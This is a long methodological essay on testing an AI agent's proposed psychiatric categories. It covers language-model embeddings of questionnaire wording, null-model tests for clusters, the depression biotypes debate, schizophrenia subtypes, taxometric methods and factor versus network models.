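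Joseph Kambeitz and Kai Vogeley led a broader psychiatric study, published in *Nature Mental Health* in 2025. It covered more than 50,000 questionnaires on depression, anxiety, psychosis risk and autism, according to the University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis*, and used the language models GPT-3, Llama and BERT. In the team's pre-publication figures, the correlation between wording and answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.57 across four data sets of 1,099 to 39,755 people. Squaring these values shows that wording accounted for 3% to 32% of the variation in how strongly pairs of answers were correlated. When the team trained further models to predict the correlations from the embeddings, the range rose to 0.33 to 0.81. Those higher figures don't show how well text alone predicts the correlations, because the further models had learned from people's answers.

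A language model can link two symptoms without seeing any patient's answers if its training text has linked them many times. The University of Cologne correctly stresses that the language models reproduced associations between symptoms without access to the specific data. But psychiatrists have written for generations about the association it gives as an example, between lack of drive and loss of pleasure.

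A study of personality questions shows how much prior exposure can matter. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) adjusted an embedding model using 200,000 pairs of questions and data on how people answered them, then used it to embed 4,452 questions from a public collection of personality scales. The model's predictions correlated with the real correlations among answers at 0.96 on average for questions used in this training, but only 0.64 for other questions. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would badly overrate the model. With a commercial language model, the reviewer usually can't find out which questionnaires and results were in the training text, and so can't tell whether to expect accuracy closer to the first figure or the second.

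Wulff and Mata also found that embeddings can contradict the existing names. They flagged 504 possible mismatches, which were pairs of scales with similar names but different content, or different names but similar content. One scale called "orderliness", for instance, was about keeping a room tidy, while another was about liking routine. Regrouping the 459 scales under 68 labels reduced the number of mismatches to 228. An AI that works from embeddings therefore doesn't necessarily repeat the taxonomy in its training text. But Wulff and Mata counted the mismatches before and after with the same embeddings that produced the new groups, so the reduction isn't evidence that the 68 labels describe people better. The count also depends on cut-offs they derived by assuming that the collection contains between 5 and 100 distinct constructs.

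### Separating text from experience

Memory of particular questionnaires can't explain all of these results. Yanitski and Westbury describe a preregistered study in which Hommel and Arslan tested their model on new questions. After adjusting for sampling error, its predictions correlated 0.59 with the real correlations. *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* (Milano, Pizzo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.57 for the 58 questions of a new scale of distress among students, without training on the students' answers. Both figures are close to Wulff and Mata's 0.64. Most of the predictive power therefore seems to come from general knowledge of language and mental illness, which a reviewer cannot remove by changing a few sentences.

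*Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* used a questionnaire that was new to both the language models and the participants. Groups based on text matched 77% of the factors in the participants' answers. The paper attributes the 16 mismatches to the text-based groups combining problems by surface similarity instead of by the psychology behind them.

Although the questions in this study were new, the models had learned from a great deal of text about the problems the questionnaire covered. The 77% match therefore shows that common ideas about mental illness agree fairly well with what people report, but not that the models could have found a grouping nobody had written about. The 16 mismatches are more useful to someone reviewing an AI proposal, because there the participants' answers contain something the text lacks. Determining whether that is a psychological mechanism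 requires separate evidence.

In *Language or Syndrome?*, Kojima, Soda and Yamashita (2026) compared embeddings of a questionnaire's wording with the answers of 985 people. As Yanitski and Westbury report, the questionnaire had 145 questions in Japanese, and both the embeddings and the answers produced a general factor, a single dimension on which every symptom loads. The two general factors were nearly identical, with a congruence of 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern of loadings. The narrower factors differed. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in the answers but not in the wording, plausibly because they occur together in people even though people describe them differently.

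The congruence of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it seems, because congruence is high whenever all the loadings are positive, even if they follow different patterns. Suppose three symptoms load 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the factor from the text, and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the factor from the answers. The order is reversed, yet the congruence is 0.86. Embeddings also make a general factor likely whatever the questions are about, because almost any two sentences have some similarity. An agent therefore learns very little about patients by finding a general factor in text.

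The self-reports in this study were more strongly associated with participants' mental health histories than the embeddings were. Because a history records what happened to a person rather than how a symptom is worded, this is good evidence that the answers contain clinically relevant information that the wording of the symptoms lacks. However, participants' histories also depend on which diagnoses their doctors believed in.

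HiTOP's structure might merely reflect how researchers wrote the questionnaires, so another study, *Uncovering psychopathology structure in the naturalistic language of online mental health communities*, instead used 87,007 posts from 27 Reddit forums, each devoted to a diagnosis or a problematic personality trait. The researchers embedded the posts, computed how similar the forums were to one another and ran a factor analysis on the similarities. Six factors resembled HiTOP's broad dimensions, including internalizing, substance use and thought disorder. At higher levels, the structure differed from HiTOP's, and its general factor reflected whether people attributed their problems to causes inside or outside themselves.

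The result makes it less likely that HiTOP is merely a product of how researchers word their questions. It is weaker evidence that HiTOP reflects patients' experience independently of psychiatry. People who post in a forum for a diagnosis have often read about that diagnosis and may describe themselves in its terms. The researchers also started from 27 existing groups, most of which formed around psychiatric labels. An analysis like this can show which forums belong together, but it can't show that a single forum mixes two quite different conditions.

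Online text does not always reproduce the official categories. *The Structure of Psychopathology on Reddit* (2026) compared a network of disorders from Reddit communities with one based on the World Health Organization's diagnostic criteria. Only 13% of the links appeared in both networks. The groupings scored 0.295 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An AI that has learned from both forums and manuals will therefore not necessarily agree with the manuals, and its categories might instead repeat how people talk about disorders online.

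### Whether patients' answers are a fair standard

Most of these studies check text against people's answers to questionnaires, but those answers may also depend on the wording. Anyone who agrees with "I lie awake at night" will probably agree with "I have trouble sleeping" because the sentences mean nearly the same thing, so we learn little about insomnia from the correlation between the two answers.

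Arnulf and colleagues made this argument in 2014, using surveys about working life. Yanitski and Westbury report that similarity of wording explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations among answers. Arnulf and colleagues concluded that the meaning of survey questions largely determines how the answers relate to one another. *What are we really measuring?* argues that the influence of wording often matches or exceeds that of the psychological attributes a questionnaire is meant to measure.

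Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, makes the more basic objection that questionnaire scores are not measurements. Uher compares them to prices. A shopkeeper can measure the weight of apples with a scale, but people set the price for their own purposes. Questionnaire scores, like prices, can be useful and even predict things, but in Uher's view psychologists mistake people's judgments of sentences for measurements of what the sentences describe. If so, a researcher who checks an AI's text-based categories against questionnaire answers is comparing text with more text.

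The objection is serious, but a correlation between wording and answers does not show which explains the other. People may have given "anxious" and "nervous" similar meanings because they noticed that the same individuals tend to be both. Feraco and Toffalini (2025), in *SEMbeddings*, describe this idea, that words partly reflect the behavior and feelings they stand for, as a foundation of personality research. They add that language models can't directly detect other reasons why answers go together, such as genes or social circumstances.

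Wording also doesn't explain some patterns in the answers. In Arnulf and colleagues' data, it predicted almost nothing about the answers to a personality inventory, though newer language models have done better on such inventories. It also doesn't explain the link between insomnia and physical symptoms in the Japanese study. Yanitski and Westbury point out that answers should differ from what the wording predicts wherever one symptom causes another. For example, a panic attack can make a person worry about the next one and so avoid going out, but "I avoid going out" is not similar in meaning to "I have panic attacks".

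Another reply is that patients answer differently even though they all read the same 40 sentences. The meaning of the sentences can't by itself explain why one patient agrees with 30 of them and another with five. The patients must differ in some way, even if it is partly in how they use words. Kojima and colleagues' finding about mental health histories suggests that some of this difference is clinically relevant.

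Uher could accept all of this and still deny that the answers measure anything, since scores can predict outcomes without being measurements. How much this matters depends on what the agent claims in its claim sheet. It claims that its categories help psychiatrists choose a treatment, and prediction is enough for that. If it claimed to measure sensitivity to threat, Uher's objection would apply in full. In either case, the reviewer should not treat questionnaire answers as an independent standard. The answers are most informative where they differ from what the questionnaire's wording alone would predict, or where they predict something known from a source other than a questionnaire.

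### Testing the agent's categories

The easiest test is to hide the wording of the questions. The reviewer replaces the 40 questions with the codes Q1 to Q40, puts them in a new order, removes the patients' diagnoses, and has the agent repeat its analysis in a fresh session without access to the literature. The agent should then have no way of knowing that Q17 is about sleep. If it again forms three groups and places most patients as before, the groups come from the patients' answers, not its training text.

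The reviewer can also do the reverse, keeping the wording but removing the relationships between the answers. For each question separately, a program randomly shuffles the 4,000 answers among the patients. The same number of people still report insomnia, but insomnia is no longer correlated with fatigue or any other symptom, except by chance. An agent that relies on the answers should report that it finds no meaningful groups. If it again proposes groups very similar to A, B and C, perhaps with a persuasive explanation of why those symptoms belong together, it has taken them from its training text.

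Diagnostic names need a separate test because a name alone can lead the agent to draw on the literature about that disorder. *Encoding of pretrained large language models mirrors the genetic architectures* used two embeddings for each of six disorders, one based on the DSM's description and the other on the name alone. A reviewer can adapt this design by giving the agent the same short patient descriptions with the right diagnosis, a wrong one and none. The agent is following the label if it moves a description of panic attacks to another category when the reviewer labels that description "major depression".

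Testing the categories with new questions takes more work. People who have not seen A, B or C write 40 new questions about the same complaints, avoiding phrases that appear in manuals and well-known questionnaires. For example, "I feel hopeless about the future" might become "I have stopped making plans for next month". They keep the new questions off the internet and away from the agent until new patients have answered both sets. If the categories depend on stock phrases, many patients will change category between the two sets. The test cannot rule out that the agent relied on general knowledge about depression and anxiety, because the new questions are about them too.

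For that reason, the reviewer also needs a taxonomy built from embeddings alone to compare with the agent's. Suppose its three groups of patients are the same sizes as A, B and C. If the two taxonomies were unrelated, they would still agree on about 34.5% of patients (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²), or 1,380 of the 4,000. If they agreed on 3,800, the agent could have produced nearly the same categories without analyzing the answers. If they agreed on 2,600, text could account for a good part of the proposal, but not for where the agent placed the other 1,400 patients.

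One text-only taxonomy isn't enough, because different models give different results. When Yanitski and Westbury analyzed a 50-question personality inventory, their criteria favored five factors with the largest embedding model and six with two smaller ones. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) had language models group the questions in questionnaires on depression, psychosis risk, mania and other conditions. Asking a GPT model for the symptoms behind the questions gave groupings closer to the experts' than clustering embeddings did, though the experts agreed with one another more than with either method. The reviewer should therefore build several text-only taxonomies, including one made by asking a language model to sort the 40 questions into three groups, and use the one closest to A, B and C.

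A difference from the text-only taxonomy does not count against the agent, because patients' answers can support a structure that nobody would guess from the questions. Yanitski and Westbury report that in Feraco and Toffalini's data on character strengths, every model of the questionnaire's structure that fitted the wording also fitted the answers of 31,697 people, but so did about half of the models that did not fit the wording.

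The last step is to check what the patients' answers added, using the 1,400 patients whom the two taxonomies place differently. Neither taxonomy took past treatment into account, so the reviewer can compare how well each one separates the patients in this group who did well on an antidepressant from those who did not. If the agent's categories do this better, its analysis has probably picked up something about patients that the wording did not supply. Past records are only a rough guide, because doctors did not assign those treatments at random.

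The trial on the claim sheet can give a firmer answer if, before it starts, the reviewer adds another group in which psychiatrists choose the treatment using the text-only categories. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients recover when psychiatrists use the DSM diagnosis and the total symptom score, and 57 recover when they use either the agent's categories or the text-only ones. The agent's categories would pass the test on the claim sheet, which requires five extra recoveries per 100. But categories based only on the wording of the 40 questions would have worked just as well, so the agent's search for patterns in 4,000 patients' answers would have added no benefit.

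## Testing whether the proposed groups exist in the data

Even if the agent formed A, B and C from patients' answers rather than its training text, the three groups may not exist. An algorithm set to find three groups will return three, whatever the data. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that these groups can differ greatly even when the population contains no groups.

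An algorithm can produce groups that differ greatly even when the data contain no separate groups. Suppose the severity of patients' illness follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most patients are near the middle, and there is no gap anywhere. If an algorithm splits them into two groups at the mean, average severity is 0.80 in the upper half and −0.80 in the lower half (the exact figure is √(2/π)). The halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and group membership accounts for 64% of the variance in severity. Psychologists would normally call both figures very large. A significance test would also give a tiny p-value, but only because the algorithm created the difference by splitting patients on severity.

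Evidence from outside the questionnaire can mislead in the same way. Suppose severity correlates 0.3 with the number of days patients take off work. The two halves will then differ in days off by about 0.48 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.6), which with 4,000 patients is about 15 times the standard error. This difference follows from severity alone, since sicker people miss more work. But it would look like independent support for the groups, because the agent could truthfully report that it never used days off to form them. The same is true of anything else related to severity, including response to treatment.

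The figures are even higher with three groups. An algorithm that keeps each group as compact as possible would divide the same curve into groups of 27%, 46% and 27%. These groups would account for 81% of the variance, and the top and bottom groups would differ in days off by 0.73 standard deviations.

A reviewer therefore needs results that a smooth spread of patients would not also produce.

### Comparison with data that have no groups

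Researchers often choose the number of groups with the Calinski-Harabasz index, which divides the variance between groups by the variance within them and adjusts for the number of groups and patients. They compute it for two groups, three groups and so on, and keep the number of groups with the highest value. This finds the best number of groups, assuming that groups exist. If 4,000 patients' scores form a single bell curve, cutting it in half gives an index of about 7,000, so a high value is little evidence by itself that the groups are real.

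Simulation can show what clustering score to expect if the data contain no distinct groups. A program calculates the averages and correlations in the real data, then draws perhaps 1,000 artificial data sets of the same size from one smooth distribution with the same averages and correlations. It runs the same clustering on each, including the choice of how many groups to keep. If 300 of the 1,000 artificial data sets score at least as high as the real one (p = 0.30), the algorithm may well have just divided a smooth spread into groups.

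A good result is convincing only if the artificial data resemble the real data in everything except the groups. Bi and colleagues warn that the method fails if the simulation leaves out a feature that produces false groups. Skew is a common one. If most patients never have panic attacks and a few have many, the real data can look more clustered than data simulated from a symmetrical bell curve, even if they contain no groups. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, cite simulations in which common clustering methods found too many clusters in realistically distributed data.

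Comparing the real answers with the shuffled ones that the reviewer used to check for memorized categories can't establish that the groups exist. Shuffling removes the links between symptoms, so a better fit to the real answers shows only that symptoms occur together, which a single dimension of severity would also explain.

### Resampling, held-out patients and new sites

Some groups depend on a handful of unusual patients. To detect this, the reviewer can repeat the analysis many times on random subsets, say 80% of the patients each time, and count how many people stay in the same category. Each repetition has to include every step that used the data. If a researcher uses all the patients to pick the 50 most promising measurements from 5,000, and then repeats only the clustering on each subset, the groups will seem more stable than they are, because the same chance patterns influenced the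 choice of measurements for every run.

Stable groups can still be artificial. For example, an algorithm might divide patients into two groups by cutting a single bell curve at its average. That average shifts by only about 0.016 standard deviations from one sample of 4,000 patients to another, so fewer than 1% of patients would typically change groups if the algorithm repeated the cut on a new sample.

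A flexible method can also overfit, meaning that it finds patterns in noise. To guard against this, the reviewer can build the whole model on some of the patients and measure how well it fits the others. For categories, the reviewer can derive the membership rule from half of the patients and apply it to the other half, then cluster that second half from scratch and see how often the two sets of assignments agree. An agent can try hundreds of combinations of questions and numbers of groups before it reports one, so the reviewer should also ask for a record of everything it tried.

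Held-out patients from the same clinics were referred in the same ways as the other patients and assessed by the same staff with the same equipment. If 900 of the 4,000 patients came from a clinic that specializes in panic attacks, one of the agent's categories might consist mostly of that clinic's patients. The category would reappear in every random half of the data but probably not at a general hospital in another city.

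### Comparison with a purely dimensional model

Groups that pass all these tests might still be crude divisions of something continuous. To check, the reviewer can fit a model that scores each patient on one or more dimensions instead of assigning them to a group, and compare its predictions with those from group membership.

In the bell-curve example, severity accounts for 9% of the variance in days off work (0.3 squared), while the half a patient belongs to accounts for only 5.7%. Once the severity score is known, the group adds nothing to the prediction. If a real boundary separated two illnesses and days off jumped at that boundary, group membership would improve the prediction even for two patients with nearly the same score.

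### The four biotypes of depression

A well-known study of depression shows what can happen when researchers skip some of these tests. In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) used brain scans of people at rest to compute how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of 258 brain regions. This gave more than 33,000 "connections" per person.

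The researchers looked for groups among 220 patients with treatment-resistant depression. They first selected the 178 brain connections that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms. Then they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combination of connections that correlates most strongly with a weighted combination of symptoms. This gave two brain scores, one correlated with loss of pleasure and slowness and the other with anxiety and insomnia. Clustering patients on these scores produced four groups, or "biotypes", each with 20% to 34% of the patients.

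The evidence looked strong. Computer programs could distinguish patients of each biotype from healthy people with a sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%, and the biotypes predicted response to magnetic stimulation of the brain. Overall severity was 15% to 16% lower in one biotype but did not differ among the other three, so the four were not simply levels of severity. Drysdale and colleagues also used brain scans to assign 92 further patients to biotypes, and the symptoms in each group resembled those in the corresponding original group.

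However, they chose four groups mainly because the Calinski-Harabasz index was highest for four. They did not test whether four groups fit the data better than no groups. They also calculated the correlation between brain connectivity and symptoms in the same patients they had used to select the connections, which was bound to inflate it.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. The first two correlations between brain and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, and a conventional significance test gave p-values below 0.0001. They then shuffled the symptom scores so that each scan was paired with another patient's symptoms, and repeated the whole analysis, including the selection of connections, 1,999 times. The shuffled data often produced correlations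 as high as the real ones (p = 0.64 and 0.99). When they fitted the model to nine tenths of the patients and tested it on the rest, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

The method had far too many adjustable weights for the number of people in the data. It fitted weights for 150 connections to 187 people, or about 1.3 people per connection, whereas the textbooks that Dinga and colleagues cite recommend 10 to 42 people per variable.

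The groups did no better. The Calinski-Harabasz index was highest for three groups, but data simulated from a single normal distribution often scored as high (p = 0.45). The silhouette index, which compares patients' distances to others in their own group with their distances to patients in other groups, gave p = 0.19. The Calinski-Harabasz value was 109, which implies that the three groups accounted for about 54% of the variance in the two brain scores. Cutting a round, featureless cloud of points into three equal wedges would give almost exactly the same figure. Leaving one person out of the analysis was enough to change the groups.

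This was not an exact replication. By their questionnaire scores, 30% of the Dutch patients were not depressed when scanned and another 34% had only mild symptoms. A quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression, although leaving them out led to similar conclusions. Patients rated their own symptoms, whereas clinicians rated them in the original study. The scans came from four sites whose patients differed in severity. Dinga and colleagues therefore could not say that the original biotypes were false, but they showed that the method can produce near-perfect correlations and clear groups when neither is real.

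Drysdale's team replied by reanalyzing their original 220 patients, and *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression* (Mihalik, Adams and Huys, 2020) summarizes the exchange. Without a correction for overfitting, the median correlation between brain and symptoms in held-out patients was about 0. Dinga and colleagues had found the same result in their patients, so this largely answers the objection that they had studied the wrong ones, at least for the correlations. With regularization, a correction that penalizes extreme weights, the median rose to 0.85. Brain and symptoms did seem to be linked, but the reply left open whether the four groups would reappear.

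Mihalik and colleagues also noted that the Dutch study could hardly have detected a real association, because even shuffled data produced correlations of about 0.99. Its results are therefore poor evidence that brain connections and symptoms are unrelated.

Members of the original team later tried again with better methods. Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, studied 328 patients scanned at one site, some of whom had been in the first study. Using regularization, they found three dimensions linking brain and symptoms. In held-out patients, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.47, far below 0.99 and well below 0.85, but clearly better than chance. Clustering on the dimensions again gave four groups.

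The case for the groups is weaker than the case for the dimensions, which is now fairly good. Dunlop and colleagues compared their groups with groups from data in which they had shuffled the symptom scores. Shuffling destroys the link between brain and symptoms, so the real data could produce better groups just because that link exists, even if patients vary smoothly along it. Comparing the real data with simulated patients who had the link but no groups would have been a more direct test.

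The groups may not be needed to predict how patients respond to treatment. Dinga and colleagues imagined a patient near the border between two biotypes, whose predicted chance of responding to magnetic stimulation jumps from 80% to 20% after a slight change in brain scores. If the true chance varies smoothly, a doctor would predict the response better from the scores themselves.

### Brain subtypes of schizophrenia

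Research on schizophrenia has had similar problems. *Subtyping Schizophrenia Using Brain Imaging*, a review by Yu, Ge and Frangou (2026), covers 18 studies that used clustering to group patients by their brain scans. Three patterns recurred: reduced brain structure in many regions, reductions in a few regions, and a largely normal brain. But the regions involved varied considerably, and no subtype was consistently reproduced. The subtypes were also not reliably linked to symptoms, although patients with widespread reductions tended to be more ill.

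Three groups with many, a few and hardly any affected brain regions are what one would expect from cutting a single scale of severity into three. Van Haren (2026) notes in *Does Biological Subtyping of Brain Structure in Schizophrenia Bring Us Personalized Psychiatry?* that results differed between groups of patients even when researchers used the same family of algorithms, so different methods don't explain all the disagreement over the details. Van Haren adds that a program that only separates milder from more severe cases might still help with prognosis, but would not have identified different diseases.

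*Neurostructural subgroup in 4291 individuals with schizophrenia* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its main analysis covered 4,222 patients from 41 cohorts worldwide and used SuStaIn, an algorithm that groups patients by the order in which brain regions seem to lose gray matter. The loss appeared to begin in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in one subtype (2,622 patients) and in deeper structures such as the hippocampus in the other (1,600 patients).

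Jiang and colleagues built the model separately on two halves of the patients, and the two versions put 91.3% of people in the same subtype. Two unrelated divisions of these sizes would agree on about 53%. The subtypes also appeared in Europe, North America and East Asia, so they are unlikely to result from how one site recruited or scanned its patients. They do not look like mild and severe schizophrenia either, since their average totals on a standard symptom scale were 70.0 and 68.6, and their average age and length of illness were almost the same.

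These results address several objections to the smaller studies, but they do not show that schizophrenia comes in two types. Jiang and colleagues chose two groups because that number gave the best agreement between the halves. This comparison can't test whether patients should be divided at all, because the halves always agree when everyone is in one group. Even if patients varied smoothly from mostly cortical to mostly deep loss, a large study would still tend to divide the range in the same place each time. The order of loss is also inferred from single scans, and Jiang and colleagues caution that SuStaIn's sequences do not directly reflect how the illness progresses.

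### A depression study that used null models

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder*, compared the groups they found with data that had no groups. They tested how long 272 patients with depression needed to see a moving pattern to tell which way it was going, and how much this varied from trial to trial. Clustering split the patients into a group of 67 who did poorly and a group of 205 who performed about as well as healthy people.

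The two groups were more distinct than groups from simulated normal data or shuffled data (p < 0.01 for both). The groups barely changed when Cai and colleagues left out a fifth of the patients. A second sample of 63 patients, tested at a different site with different equipment, split in nearly the same proportions, with 27% in the poorly performing group. When each sample's patients were classified using the other sample's groups, the results matched their original groups for 92% of patients in one sample and 84% in the other, compared with about 62% expected by chance.

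This is much better evidence than Drysdale and colleagues had for four biotypes. The remaining doubt is that the simulated data came from a symmetrical normal distribution. Viewing times cannot fall below zero, and measures like this often have a long tail of high values. Patients in that tail could look like a compact minority even if performance worsened gradually from the best patient to the worst, and the simulation would not reproduce this. Three groups also did better than the simulated data, so the comparison did not by itself show that there were two. A simulation with the same skew, or a model with a single dimension of visual performance, would provide a stricter test.

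The practical importance of the groups is also uncertain. Patients in the poorly performing group had more cognitive problems in both samples, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.03 in each), and Cai and colleagues compared several kinds of symptom.

### Tests for categories against dimensions

Taxometric analysis is a family of methods for testing whether people fall into two categories or vary along a dimension. Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed these methods. In one of them, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), a researcher ranks patients by one symptom, such as insomnia, and splits the ranking at many points. At each cut, the researcher takes a second symptom, such as fatigue, and subtracts its average among the patients below the cut from its average among those above.

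One test divides people at a cutoff on one symptom and measures the difference between the two sides' average scores on a second symptom. Repeating this at many cutoffs gives a curve. If both symptoms are continuous and have a correlation of 0.3, the difference is 0.48 standard deviations for a cutoff at the average, 0.54 for a cutoff one standard deviation to either side, and 0.73 for a cutoff two standard deviations out, so the curve is lowest in the middle. If there are two distinct groups, the difference tends to be greatest at the cutoff that separates them best, so the curve has a peak. Real curves are often ambiguous, so researchers now simulate both kinds of data and calculate which kind the real curve resembles more.

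*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 317 findings from 183 articles that used such simulations. Findings that supported dimensions outnumbered those that supported categories by five to one. Mental disorders were no more likely to look like categories than ordinary personality traits were. The six remaining candidates for real categories were autism, alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, suicide risk and pedophilia.

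After allowing for the subject studied, Haslam and colleagues found that studies that made this comparison with simulations were 4.88 times more likely to favor dimensions than studies that didn't. They concluded that many of the older categories were probably spurious. An earlier review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012), had counted 38.9% of findings as categorical, but a much smaller share of the more recent ones.

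Even autism has weaker support as a category than its place on the list suggests. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and disorders of language and reading. The studies of ADHD and language impairment mostly supported dimensions, while most of those on autism supported categories. But many of the autism studies had combined people from different sources, such as clinic patients and volunteers without a diagnosis, which leaves out many of the people in between and creates a gap in the data. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated a purely continuous trait and sampled people in this way, the tests consistently found categories that did not exist.

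Given the five-to-one ratio, a reviewer has good reason to be initially doubtful of a claim like "A is a discrete entity". The ratio is weaker evidence on whether A, B and C are useful, because most taxometric studies test for a single boundary, not for three groups among people who are already patients.

### The invented case

The reviewer now applies these tests to A, B and C. The agent has already seen all 4,000 patients, so each analysis runs in a fresh session, with the wording of the questions replaced by codes.

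For the first test, the reviewer needs artificial patients who answer 40 yes-or-no questions but do not fall into groups. A program draws 40 continuous scores for each artificial patient from one smooth distribution and counts each score above a threshold as a "yes". It sets the thresholds so that each question gets as many yeses as it did from the real patients, and chooses the correlations between scores so that artificial patients answer "yes" to any two questions together as often as real patients did. This reproduces rare symptoms and their skew, which a plain normal distribution would miss.

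As before, the numbers are invented and the reviewer sets the pass marks in advance.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial patients without groups | At most 50 of 1,000 artificial data sets form groups as distinct as the real ones | 12 |
| Whole analysis repeated on random 80% samples | On average, at least 80% of patients keep their category | 93% |
| Held-out half | The rule from one half and a new clustering of the other agree on at least 70% of patients | 86% |
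| 1,000 new patients from other cities | The old rule and a new clustering agree on at least 70% of patients | 81% |
| Severity alone | The total symptom score puts at most 3,000 of the 4,000 patients in the same category as the agent did | 3,600 |

For the last test, the reviewer counts each patient's symptoms, regardless of which symptoms they are. The 1,600 patients with the fewest symptoms go into one group, the next 1,400 into a second and the remaining 1,000 into a third. These groups match A, B and C for 3,600 of the 4,000 patients, compared with the 1,380 expected by chance. On average, patients in A have 11 of the 40 symptoms, those in B have 20 and those in C have 30, so the agent's categories largely correspond to mild, moderate and severe illness.

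The four good results are consistent with this. If the patients came from family doctors, outpatient clinics and hospital wards, each source would supply people at a different level of severity, with fewer in between. The total scores would then bunch at three levels, as in Toffalini and colleagues' simulation, and would bunch again in any city where the researchers recruited in the same way.

This result stops the review. Under the claim sheet, the categories must outperform both the DSM diagnosis and the total symptom score. Since the total score almost determines the category, psychiatrists in both arms of the trial would have nearly the same information, and the trial would have little chance of showing the required benefit. The agent can submit a new claim sheet that proposes a severity score instead, but psychiatrists already have several severity scores.

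Failing only the first test would have been less serious. If 300 of the 1,000 artificial data sets had formed groups as distinct as the real ones, the reviewer would have rejected the claim that patients cluster into three groups. The claim about treatment could still have held, because a cut-off can be useful without a natural boundary, as with blood pressure. But the agent would have had to justify its cut-offs between A, B and C, and show that psychiatrists do better with three labels than with the continuous scores behind them.

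## Choosing between factor models and network models

After the severity test, the agent drops the three categories and submits a new claim sheet. It now proposes that a single unobserved variable, "general distress", causes all 40 symptoms. On this account, patients in A, B and C had mild, moderate and severe distress, respectively.

The patients' answers show that people with one symptom tend to have others, but this may be because the symptoms cause one another. Someone who sleeps badly is tired the next day, makes mistakes at work and then lies awake worrying about them. A patient could start with any one of these problems and develop the others without any general distress causing them.

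Researchers use factor models to describe symptoms that share an unobserved cause, and network models to describe symptoms that affect one another. Both can fit the same answers about symptoms equally well, so a reviewer can't always choose between them by checking which fits better.

### Symptoms as effects of a factor

In a model with one factor, a patient's score on symptom i is

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

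Here η (eta) is the patient's level of the factor, such as general distress. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the symptom depends on the factor. The error εᵢ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the symptom, such as a noisy street in the case of insomnia. If the factor and the scores all have a standard deviation of 1, a loading of 0.7 means the factor accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the symptom.

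A one-factor model assumes that the errors of different symptoms are unrelated, so two symptoms can correlate only through the factor. Their correlation is the product of their loadings. If the factor is distress, and insomnia loads 0.7 on it and fatigue 0.6, the two symptoms correlate at 0.42. Among patients with the same level of distress, they would not correlate.

If a factor model is taken as a causal claim, it means that patients are sleepless and tired because they are distressed. On this view, depression and anxiety often occur in the same person (comorbidity) because one factor or two correlated factors cause the symptoms of both, and an effective treatment has to lower the factor. A pill that only improved sleep would leave patients just as tired. That is hard to believe, which helps explain why network models appeal to many researchers.

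### Symptoms as parts of a network

A network model leaves out the factor. Each symptom is a node, and a link joins two symptoms if they still correlate after one accounts for all the other symptoms. The strength of the link is this remaining correlation, called a partial correlation. With three symptoms, the partial correlation between symptoms 1 and 2 is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

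where r₁₂ is the ordinary correlation between them. Suppose insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue causes poor concentration, and each of these pairs correlates 0.7. Insomnia and poor concentration then correlate 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), but only because of fatigue. The top line of the formula is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, so the network has no link between them.

For symptoms that are either present or absent, researchers often use the Ising model, which physicists developed in the 1920s to describe magnets. Each symptom xᵢ counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and each possible combination of symptoms has the weight

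exp(Σ μᵢxᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

where the second sum includes each linked pair once. Dividing a combination's weight by the total for all combinations gives its probability. The threshold μᵢ (mu) is the symptom's own tendency to be present, and σᵢⱼ (sigma) is the strength of a link. A positive link makes it more likely that two symptoms are both present or both absent.

*An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a network with five symptoms. Irritability, chronic worry and sleep problems are symptoms of generalized anxiety disorder, while weight problems, depressed mood and sleep problems are symptoms of depression. In this network, worry can lead to depressed mood only by disturbing sleep, which makes sleep problems a "bridge symptom". Comorbidity can then arise without a common cause, and treating an anxious patient's insomnia might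 prevent depression.

Two groups of patients can also have the same links between symptoms but different thresholds for activating them. *Rethinking Group Differences in Psychopathology Networks* (2026) treats symptoms and their links as a fast layer and lasting circumstances, which can make symptoms easier to activate, as a slow layer. If patients in category C have more symptoms than patients in A, this may be because debt or loneliness makes each symptom more likely, not because the symptoms are more tightly linked.

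### One set of correlations, two models

Suppose insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration each load 0.7 on general distress. Every pair then correlates 0.49. A researcher who fits a network to these correlations gets, for each pair,

(0.49 − 0.49²) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.49 / 1.49 = 0.33

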